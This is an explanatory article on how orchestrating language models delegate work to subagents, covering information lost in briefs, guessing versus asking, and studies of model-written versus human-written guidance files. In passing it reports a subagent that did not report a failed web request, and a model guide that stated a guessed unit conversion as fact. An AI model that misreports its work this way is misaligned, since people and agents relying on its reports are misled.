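# Why language models handle instructions from other language models poorly, and when narrow sub-tasks help

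## How one language model gives work to another

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web search or a command line, and running it in a loop. The model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In many current products, one of the tools starts a second agent. The first model delegates work by writing a description of it, and the second model does the work and sends back a report.

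The orchestrator is the model that holds the user's request, divides the work and writes the instructions. A subagent (some papers say "executor") is a model that the orchestrator starts for one piece of work, and its brief is the text of its instructions. The two often run on the same underlying model but have different contexts. A model's context is all the text it can see while it works, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. A hand-off is the point where work passes, in either direction, between two models that do not share a context.

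How often a model starts subagents depends heavily on the model. On the tasks of *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started them in 89% of its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in only 12 or 13%. It also depends on the product the model runs in. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, GPT-6.1-Sol started subagents on 98% of a set of long programming tasks with the default settings (Gu and Lin, *Delegent*, 2026). In OpenAI's Codex, the user has to permit subagents first, which takes one sentence (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, 2026). IBM's agent Bob asks the user to approve each subagent.

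### One delegation from start to finish

*Subagents*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces most of a small, ordinary example. Willison's website has pages that show how a chapter of a guide changed between versions, with the changed lines marked in red and green (programmers call this a diff). He gave Claude Code a screenshot of one of these pages and asked for a darker shade on the individual characters that had changed within a line.

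Claude Code, the orchestrator here, first had to find the code that implements the diff view. It gave this task to Explore, a type of subagent that can search and read files but cannot edit them. In its brief, Claude Code listed four things to look for: page templates, Python code, JavaScript and colour styles. It also told the subagent to "search thoroughly", named three directories (templates/, static/ and blog/) and suggested five keywords.

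The subagent started with that brief and no conversation history. It read through the project for a few seconds and returned a summary, which began with the function that produces the diffs and its location (guides/views.py, lines 139 to 202). Claude Code received only the summary, not the material the subagent had read, but that was enough to start editing.

The brief leaves out the purpose of the task and doesn't mention darker colours or single characters. It also adds a list of three directories to search, but the central function was in a fourth, guides/. A detail like this, which the orchestrator adds to the user's request and which may be false, is an injected assumption. This one did no harm, presumably because the keywords and the instruction to search thoroughly led the subagent to look beyond the three directories. Willison writes that models "generally have good taste in prompting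 strategies", which seems fair for a lookup like this one. The subagent didn't need to know the purpose because the orchestrator was going to make the edit itself. If the brief had asked the subagent to change the display, the same omission would have ruined the job.

### What crosses the hand-off

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for this part of Claude Code, sets out what a new subagent has in its context when it starts. For an ordinary subagent the position is roughly this:

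| Material | Does the subagent get it? |
| --- | --- |
| The brief | Yes |
| A fixed prompt for its type (explorer, planner, reviewer) | Yes |
| The project's file of standing instructions | Yes, except for the Explore and Plan types |
| Other files in the project | Only if it opens them itself |
| The user's request and the conversation so far | No |
| Files and search results the orchestrator has already read | No |
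| Decisions made and attempts that failed | Only if the brief mentions them |

The third row can surprise people. If a user has written in the standing instructions that agents should ignore a certain directory, Explore will still start without that rule unless the brief includes it.

Shared files make subagents much less isolated. Lyu and colleagues describe how Codex subagents keep their own conversations but work in the same folder as the main agent. A subagent can therefore recover anything saved there, though it has to read it again, but not a preference that the user stated in conversation and nobody wrote down. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers in its guide to put any file paths, error messages and decisions the subagent needs directly into the brief.

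A brief should also include failed attempts, which are easy to forget. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which models turn mathematics into computer-checkable proofs. Its orchestrator can attach background notes to a brief, including a list of statements already known to be false, with their counterexamples, so that the next subagent does not try to prove one of them.

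Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the manual for an agent named Hermes, contrasts a bad call with a good one in a section headed "Subagents Know Nothing". The bad call is just "Fix the error". The good one includes the file and line, the error message, the fact that one function returns an empty value when a web request lacks a certain header, and the project's location and Python version. A person given the bad call would ask which error, but a subagent cannot ask the user, because Hermes blocks the tool for clarifying questions in subagents and Claude Code withholds its equivalent. The subagent has to guess, or stop and report the problem to the orchestrator.

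Nous Research rightly presents the pair as a lesson about missing information, but the good call also includes a diagnosis. The orchestrator has already worked out why the error occurs, which leaves the subagent far less to decide. If the good call succeeds more often, we can't tell from the comparison whether that is because the subagent has more information or because it has less to work out. The good call also depends on the diagnosis being right. A wrong diagnosis would inject a detailed false assumption, and might serve the subagent worse than an instruction to investigate the error.

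Information is also lost when the subagent reports back. In Gu and Lin's system, the orchestrator has instructions to request reports of at most 150 words, and it sees none of the tool output behind them, so a problem reaches it only if the subagent includes it in the report. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a subagent that could not open a web page and did not report this. The orchestrator then kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

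Some products offer ways to reduce this isolation. Claude Code can start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. It can also resume most finished subagents with their history intact, though not Explore or Plan. Most of the evidence on delegation concerns the ordinary case, where the subagent starts from a brief.

### Why systems delegate at all

The isolation is deliberate, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are fragments of about a word or less. Willison puts the usual maximum at around 1,000,000 tokens and notes that models often do better on benchmarks below 200,000. An agent that reads many files or web pages fills its context with material it will never need again. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order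 while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, whereas a subagent could read the history and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. A shorter context also costs less, because an agent processes its whole context again at every step.

Delegation also lets several subagents work in parallel, searching different sources or examining different parts of a program. Anthropic says the main benefit of working in parallel is thoroughness, and warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall because they do so much more computing.

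An orchestrator can also give a job to a subagent whose permissions prevent it from doing damage, whatever the brief says. In the recorded sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyzes, Claude Code's Explore subagents spent 49% of their tool calls on reading and 20% on searching and edited no files, while the general-purpose type made all 41 edits. The orchestrator and its subagents can also run on different models. Nous Research recommends an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for the subagents, which use most of the tokens.

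Fresh context, one of these reasons, also has a drawback. The subagent's context is clean because it leaves out the orchestrator's conversation, but that conversation also contains the user's purpose and the earlier decisions. Passing the whole conversation to the subagent would supply this information, but the context would no longer be clean.

### Wrong results and wasted money

Delegation can produce wrong results. The subagent may answer a different question from the one the user asked. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, for example, an orchestrator sent a subagent to look for a film although the user had asked about a book. The subagent may also write code that does not fit the rest of the program.

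An interface is the set of names, inputs, outputs and errors through which one piece of software uses another. An application programming interface (API) is one kind. A fabricated interface is a nonexistent function, parameter, package or data format that a model writes code against. Addy Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes an orchestrator that splits a bookmarks program into three briefs: one for the database code, one for the rules that check input, and one for the web server that uses both. The server's subagent can't start until it has read the other two subagents' reports.

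If it did not wait, it might write the server to call a database function named getBookmarks, while the database subagent had named that function listLinks. The server would then be calling a function that doesn't exist, and the program would fail at the first request.

Lecture slides from UT Austin give the same rule in general form: a model should wait to start a task that depends on another, instead of guessing "against an interface still in motion".

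The other problem is wasted money, even though the result may be good. Measuring the waste requires a single-agent baseline, in which the same model does the whole task in one context. Anthropic's tests found that systems of several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. Sometimes the extra work is useless. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple queries, according to a company post that Willison quotes. In one experiment in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), about two-thirds of the bill went to subagents, and much of their output never reached the finished program. But delegation does not have to cost more. Gu and Lin gave the subagents' work to a small, cheap model and cut the large model's bill on long programming tasks to a third.

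### Three possible causes

When a delegated task fails, the brief may have been vague, contradictory, or wrong in its details. The remedy is a better brief, which might come from a different writer or from a template. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), every brief should state the exact question, the sources and actions allowed, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. Anthropic's shorter list for its research system calls for an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Neither list includes what the orchestrator has already tried or ruled out.

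That omission falls under a different cause, missing information. A brief can be clear, well organised and correct but still lack a fact the job depends on. Better wording doesn't fix this. Somebody has to supply the fact through a longer brief, shared notes, a fork or a chance for the recipient to ask questions. If the orchestrator never had the fact, it has to find it before writing the brief.

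The brief may also have asked for too much. A brief's scope is how many decisions, files and steps it leaves to the subagent. The same handbook warns against ever delegating "fix everything", and the remedy for too wide a scope is to split the task into smaller ones.

These remedies can work against each other, so it matters to know the cause of the problem. Splitting a task into five pieces requires five briefs and at least five hand-offs, and something can be left out at each one. Passing along the whole conversation fills the context that delegation was supposed to keep clean. A more detailed brief gives the model writing it more room to add its own assumptions.

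It is hard to tell the causes apart by reading a brief. Gu and Lin print the first briefs that two orchestrators wrote for the same job, adding module-loading flags to the interpreter of a small programming language. Claude Opus 5.5, whose briefs averaged about 130 words, asked specific questions, such as how the existing loading function resolves a path and whether it keeps a cache. GPT-6.1-Sol, whose briefs averaged about 45 words, told the subagent to inspect the loader and several related parts and to identify the functions "to change", without saying what the change was. A reader could blame bad writing, missing information or too broad a request, and each diagnosis would suggest a different fix. The brief may also have needed no fix, since GPT-6.1-Sol solved as many tasks with these subagents as without the small model.

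The common complaint that language models handle each other's prompts poorly can mean either that models write poor briefs or that they read briefs poorly. Mike Caulfield, in *I Finally Understand Why LLMs Suck at Writing Prompts*, argues that the problem is in the writing. Caulfield uses models to classify films and wanted a list of those with an "old dark house" plot, in which people gather at an isolated property and a mystery emerges. A model's version of the request added that the gathered people must themselves confront, investigate or solve the mystery, which would exclude dozens of films in which a detective arrives to do it. Caulfield's explanation is that a model constantly makes such guesses while working and drops those that prove unhelpful, but a guess written into a prompt becomes a rule for the model that receives it.

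This contradicts Willison's praise less than it seems to, because his subagent was looking something up for an orchestrator that still had the original request, whereas the criteria in Caulfield's case decided the outcome. Neither case shows whether the receiving model was also at fault, for instance by obeying a doubtful detail that a more careful reader would have questioned. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the same receiving model briefs from a model and from a person. Both briefs would need to contain the same facts, because people who rewrite a model's brief tend to add what they know.

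## Theoretical reasons to expect errors when work is handed over

Some errors in delegated work would occur even if the orchestrator wrote clearly and the subagent read carefully. A brief leaves out some of the context behind it. Subagents working in parallel cannot see each other's choices, and a model that lacks a detail tends to make one up. These problems have different remedies, and the arguments for some are stronger than for others.

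### What a brief can lose

Information theory has a result about passing things on, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer to a task, X everything in the orchestrator's context, and M the brief. The mutual information I(Y;X) measures, in bits, how far knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the orchestrator writes the brief from its context and nothing else, then

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;X)

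A brief can contain at most as much information about the right answer as the context it was written from. Suppose a user could want any of four file formats, all equally likely, and names one in conversation. The orchestrator's context now holds two bits about the format. If the brief mentions only "a spreadsheet format", and two of the four fit, one bit is left. A subagent with no other information will choose correctly half the time. A longer brief helps only if it includes the missing fact. But a good brief may keep everything in the context that bears on the right answer.

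*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) turns this into an argument about error rates. A model with the full context could write the same brief for itself, ignore everything else and apply any method that answers the question from the brief alone. Its lowest achievable error rate therefore cannot be higher than that of a model given only the brief. This means a single agent with the full context should do at least as well as a team that passes messages, if it gets the same amount of thinking and uses its context perfectly.

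They tested this on questions that require several facts chained together, from two test sets named FRAMES and MuSiQue. They used four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and set the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens of intermediate reasoning, for every design. A single agent could spend the whole cap on one attempt, while the multi-agent designs divided it among their workers. Average accuracy was as follows:

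| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Planner, then workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Planner, then workers in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Workers with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent attempts and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, no design has room for useful reasoning, so that column means little. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads by three points or more. With 10,000, it has almost no lead over three of the designs, but the two designs with a planner are still about three or four points behind. Those two most resemble delegation by brief, because the planner splits the question up, while in the other three every worker receives the whole question. This pattern fits the idea that hand-offs lose information,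 but a planner that divided questions badly would also produce it.

Tran and Kiela also read the reasoning behind the answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent was right and the sequence of workers wrong on 124 questions, with the reverse on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the workers' reasoning but not in their final answer. The same happened with the single agent in 9 of the 72, so an answer can also be lost without a hand-off.

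Other researchers have found much the same when they give a single model a fair amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons a multi-agent system had beaten one attempt by a single model, but 53 of those wins disappeared once the single model could make several attempts. In data from one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, one attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five separate attempts 74.7%. The vote used the answers that the five debaters gave before the debate began, so the discussion made the result worse in these runs. However, debaters all see the same question, while a subagent works from a brief, so the audit is better evidence about extra computation than about lost information.

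### When the inequality does not apply

The argument assumes that everything the subagent knows about the task came from the orchestrator's context. A subagent that can open files or search the web has another source and may end up knowing more than the orchestrator did. Willison's subagent found the function it was looking for in a directory the brief didn't mention. Tran and Kiela worked only with text and list tools as outside their scope, so their work doesn't cover most delegation in current products.

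Some systems give the subagent information besides the orchestrator's brief. The prompt template in *AOrchestra* (2026) puts the user's original question below the brief, marked "for reference". This adds a few dozen tokens and guards against the worst kind of loss, a brief about the wrong thing. If the orchestrator asks for a film when the user asked about a book, the subagent can see the conflict, but must then decide which instruction to follow. The orchestrator in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* can attach a memo from an earlier scouting agent, so that the agent writing a proof does not have to search the library of known results again.

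The inequality also describes an ideal reader, which a model is not. Suppose the orchestrator's context contains the number 8,051 and the task requires its prime factors. A brief that gives the factors, 83 and 97, adds no information to the number, but it saves the subagent the work of finding them. A diagnosis in a brief helps in the same way. When a context is so cluttered that the model overlooks facts in it, the model may also do better with a short brief, even if the brief loses some information.

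Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 70% of its tokens or replaced 70% with random ones, the sequence of workers overtook the single agent. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead or level. An agent's context after a long session is probably more like the context with irrelevant sentences than the one with random tokens. If so, the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that a clean context makes up for a brief that loses information, at least at the lengths they tested.

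Finally, the orchestrator may not have the information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states formally that communication can add information only if some agent holds evidence about the answer that the shared context lacks. Agents that all read the same prompt do not meet this condition. Subagents that each read different documents can, but the risk is then that information is lost in the reports they send back.

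Even when the condition is met, the result still depends on the agents passing on the facts that matter. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact was given to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36%. These agents discussed and voted as equals, and an orchestrator that requests every finding might do better. But an orchestrator that requests a short summary relies on each subagent to recognize which of its facts is decisive.

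### Two subagents guessing separately

A fact can also be missing because nobody has decided it yet. If the database and web-server subagents in Osmani's bookmarks program start at the same time, each has to guess the main function's name, whether a bookmark's identifier is a number or text, how to write dates, and so on. Suppose there are six such choices with two reasonable options each, and each subagent picks the commoner option with probability 0.8. They agree on a choice if both pick the commoner option or both pick the rarer one:

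0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Two subagents that each follow convention four times out of five have a 0.68 chance of agreeing on any one choice. Their code fits together only if they agree on all six choices, which happens about one time in ten (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). With a third subagent that depends on the same six choices, the chance falls to 2%.

The result depends on how strong the conventions are. If each subagent picks the more common option 95% of the time, the pair matches on all six choices 55% of the time, which is still poor when one mismatch can stop the program. The calculation also assumes that neither subagent looks at the other's files or runs the two parts together before finishing. Either step would catch many mismatches, though fixing them would take some work.

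Suppose instead that the orchestrator settles the six choices first and writes them into both briefs. If there is a 99% chance that both subagents follow any given choice, their code matches with probability 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. (If each subagent independently fails to follow a choice 1% of the time, the figure is 0.89.) The probability rises from 0.10 to 0.94 without a better model or smaller tasks. Dividing the work into more pieces would create more boundaries, with more choices to settle.

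Copies of one model tend to guess alike, so assuming independence underestimates how often they agree. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", and in one of its runs 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of code the same name. Suppose that shared habits make the second subagent repeat the first one's guess half the time, and that it guesses independently otherwise. The probability of agreement then rises from 0.68 to 0.84 for one choice, and from about 0.10 to about 0.35 for all six.

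But copies that agree can all be making the same mistake. If the user's existing code uses the rarer option, both subagents are likely to miss it, and a third copy that reviews their work may not notice the mistake. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

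Different models can also fail on the same tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models from four companies 280 chains of 20 programming requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 16% of chains and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would have had the same result for all ten. Shared guesses are one possible explanation, but Cuadron and Gupta attribute the overlap to particular requests that are hard for every model. Under either explanation, a second opinion from another model is less useful than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

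### Filling gaps instead of asking

A subagent that notices a gap in its brief could stop and report it, but models vary widely in how often they do. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on 69 kinds of system maintenance, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. They kept the system fixed and varied only the instruction, from a full specification to phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. The five combinations of model and product they tested asked a clarifying question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. With the vaguest references, the combinations went ahead in 36% to 81% of runs.

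The guesses were mostly bad. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did exactly what was intended fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Vague wording about the action did much less harm, because an agent that knows the target can often work out what to do with it. The exact file, branch or record is probably the most valuable thing to include in a brief.

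Whether a model asks for clarification also depends on the product it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that an explicit tool for asking explains the difference. Models do ask in conversation, where someone can reply. In a test of question answering with document search, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) counts 40.7% of the models' turns as requests for clarification and 44.2% as attempts at an answer. Subagents often have no tool for asking the user, so results from ordinary chat may overstate how often a subagent will raise a problem.

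Models sometimes guess correctly what a prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They stated ten of a task's 20 requirements in each prompt and checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models did this for 70.7% of the requirements about format, but for only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather. On average, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out.

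The successful guesses were also fragile. When Yang and colleagues moved a prompt to a newer version of the same model, performance drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An orchestrator, then, can usually leave general conventions out of a brief, but not details specific to the user and project. Those are the facts it is most likely to have learned from a conversation the subagent cannot see.

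Even a complete brief can lead to errors if it asks for too many things at once. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, close to the 99% in the calculation above. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. At 85% per choice, two subagents would match on all six interface choices only 38% of the time. This estimate is probably too low for current models, and a function name is easier to follow than a request for analogies.

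### Holding on to a guess

A wrong guess does more harm if the model sticks to it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average scores were 39% lower than when the model received the complete instruction at once. When all the pieces came in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the splitting itself had lowered scores very little.

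Models often answered before they had the facts. In the programming and mathematics tasks, they averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first answered in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only suggestive, because the models chose when to answer, and the problems they answered early may have differed from those they answered late. In a more convincing variant of the experiment, the simulated user restated every piece of information at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this variant, compared with 90.9 when it was given the same pieces in a fresh conversation. It had all the information both times, so the earlier conversation must account for most of the difference.

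This result implies that delegation can help or hurt, depending on whether the brief is complete. A subagent starts without the orchestrator's abandoned attempts, so with a complete brief it is in the same position as GPT-4o in the fresh conversation. If the brief is incomplete, the subagent is worse off than a model in the piecemeal conversation, because it never receives the missing information.

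Newer models still show the effect, though its size varies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 627 instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the piecemeal conversation lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The paper then tested whether models hold on to their guesses by replacing each of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, but the results differed widely between tasks. They rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful work. Among conversations with a right-or-wrong answer, the change corrected about half of the 595 failures but also turned 15% of the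 1,329 successes into failures. Models do get stuck on their own guesses, then, but removing their earlier replies does not reliably fix the problem.

A model's guess can also affect work after the conversation ends. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, each request went to an agent with a fresh context, which started from the previous agent's code. The new agent had no earlier replies to influence it, but any mistakes remained in the code it inherited, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often.

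### What asking is worth

The best estimate of how much missing information costs comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The model receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, who has the full requirements, before it starts to program. They ran two models under three conditions and counted the tasks on which the finished software passed every test:

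| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, missing requirements account for 69 percentage points of failure. The remaining 25 points are failures on tasks for which it had everything it needed, so they must have another cause, such as the difficulty of the work. Asking questions closed a little over 60% of the 69-point gap. The jobs came from human clients, so a gap this large can arise even when no model wrote the request.

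The 6% overstates how badly a model guesses what a client wants. The tests call the finished program in a fixed way and expect output in a fixed form, but the initial request leaves out some of those details. A program that does what the client had in mind can therefore fail because it uses a different name for an input. This is the same as the six-choices problem, with the tests in place of the second subagent. The gain from asking may also be overstated, because the instructions told the models to clarify such details. Without that instruction, models may not notice that anything is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which tested models on incomplete bug reports, found that they struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, although their results improved by up to 74% when they did ask.

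A subagent could ask its orchestrator for a missing fact, which is less disruptive than interrupting the user. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent can finish, stop because the approach is not worth pursuing, or choose "revise", which sends the task back with its findings and the change that would let it continue. The subagent can then avoid guessing, but only if it notices that a fact is missing and the orchestrator has that fact or can get it from the user.

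## Experiments on instructions written by models and by people

The errors described so far could occur whether a person or a model wrote the brief. The experiments that come closest to comparing the two as writers use standing documents, which an agent reads before many different tasks, rather than briefs for a single job.

### Guidance files for coding agents

Many software projects contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with notes for coding agents on how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Developers write some of these files themselves, but many coding products have a command that makes the model write one.

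*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files written by models with ones written by people. It used 138 tasks, a mix of bug fixes and new features, from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added such a file. Four combinations of product and model attempted each task once with no file, once with a file generated by the product's own command, and once with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the code passed every test.

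| Product and model | No file | Model's file | Developers' file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files beat the models' files by about four points on average. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But neither kind of file gave results reliably different from those with no file. On 300 more tasks from well-known projects, which had no developers' files, the models' files lowered the average by half a point.

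Both kinds of file raised the cost of a task. The models' files raised it by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the others. Tasks cost nearly as much with developers' files. With Sonnet 4.5, the average cost per task was $1.15 without a file, $1.33 with a model's file and $1.30 with a developer's. The agents followed the instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which mostly explains the extra cost.

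Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the models' files mostly repeated documentation the agent could already read. They had the models write their files, then deleted all the other documentation from the projects. The agents now did 2.7% better on average with a model's file than without one, and better than with a developers' file. This test left out Claude Code because of its cost. A model that writes from the project alone can summarise it competently, but it cannot add what the developers know and never wrote down. The difference in results between models' and developers' files therefore seems to come mostly from what the writers know. Stronger writers also did not reliably help, which fits this explanation. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote the files for the two weaker models, results improved by 2% on the well-known projects and fell by 3% on the others.

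The same paper also reports a much larger effect that favours the model as author. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the bug reports for the well-known projects in a standard format, with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. Without a guidance file, GPT-5.2 solved 57.0% of the tasks from the original reports and 70.8% from the rewritten ones, while Qwen3-30B-Coder went from 30.3% to 46.9%. This time the model had more information than the person who reported the bug, because it could see the finished fix, so in both experiments the better text came from the author with more information. The researchers told the model not to give the solution away, though some hints may have slipped through.

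Guidance files written by people are not always useful either. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, taken from three projects with well-regarded guidance files. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri also read the near misses and found that the agents failed because of programming mistakes, such as introducing a bug into an optimisation, rather than because they lacked a fact about the project. The only visible benefit came from a warning that one project's full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often, and its average time per attempt on that project fell from 45 minutes to 34.

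### Guides that models write for themselves

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when a task requires it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of product and model.

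For three of the combinations, they also tested skills that the model wrote for itself. One session read the task and wrote a guide without solving it, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only that guide. This setup resembles an orchestrator writing for a subagent.

| Product and model | No guide | Model's own guide | Curated guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
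| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models' own guides lowered scores by 8 to 12 points compared with no guide. The experiment's design doesn't quite support the conclusion that models are bad at writing instructions.

Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that were significantly easier with the curated guides, and chose those guides from the top quarter for quality, so some of the curated guides' lead comes from this selection. The selection doesn't explain why the models' guides did worse than no guide, so Li and colleagues examined 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs with especially large differences between conditions. In 10 of them, the second session never opened or mentioned the guide. If those runs were typical, most guides in these two products went unread, so bad writing explains little of the 11-point fall there, and the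 cause of the fall remains unclear. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the guide sometimes used up the time for the task. One run ended with the guide unfinished, although the model had already produced a correct answer while preparing it.

A few guides did mislead their readers. One task is to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. In its guide, the model stated as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and it supplied a script to convert them. Both sessions that received the guide ran the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated guide contained a warning against this assumption. But ten days later, Li and colleagues changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading, so the units were open to interpretation. The model's mistake was to state a plausible reading as fact,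 which left the next session no reason to check.

The most successful of the audited guides was for a task about web pages that shift while loading. In it, the model listed the components at fault, the order in which to fix them, and the page elements the tests would check. Claude Code passed every attempt with this guide and none with the curated one. Li and colleagues rightly count this as leaking the answer, because a skill should work for a whole class of tasks. When an orchestrator writes for a single job, its instructions don't need to generalize, so a list of the exact components at fault would make an excellent brief.

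The curated guides helped most when they contained something the model would not have worked out. In a task on flood risk, nearly every run without a guide used an unsuitable statistical method. The curated guide named the standard one, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar pattern in finance, with 5,280 evaluations per condition. Average scores were 0.366 without a guide, 0.371 with the models' own guides and 0.528 with curated ones. The gain was largest in portfolio construction, where the curated guides included already validated solvers, and only 0.054 in the analysis of company fundamentals. Working code seems to account for much of the advantage, so comparisons of this kind are weak evidence about whether people or models write better prose.

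Longer guides were not better. In *SkillsBench*, curated guides in the shortest quarter by length raised pass rates by 19.0 points, and those in the next quarter raised them by 21.5. The gain fell to 14.5 points for longer guides and to 0.7 for the longest. That last group contains only five tasks, and nobody tested long and short versions of the same guide, so those tasks may have been ones where any guide would help less. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between the length of a guidance file and success. There is better evidence that rigid procedures can lower performance. Curated guides reduced the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

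### When a guess becomes a rule

The millimetre error is an example of the problem Caulfield described in the "old dark house" case, where a model turned its own guess about the plot into a requirement. Caulfield distinguishes a "contract" prompt, which sets out what the user wants and the standard for success, from an "intermediate" prompt, which is the model's working elaboration of that request, with search terms, examples and provisional criteria. Caulfield argues that when someone asks a model to write a prompt, the model writes down the elaboration as if it were the contract.

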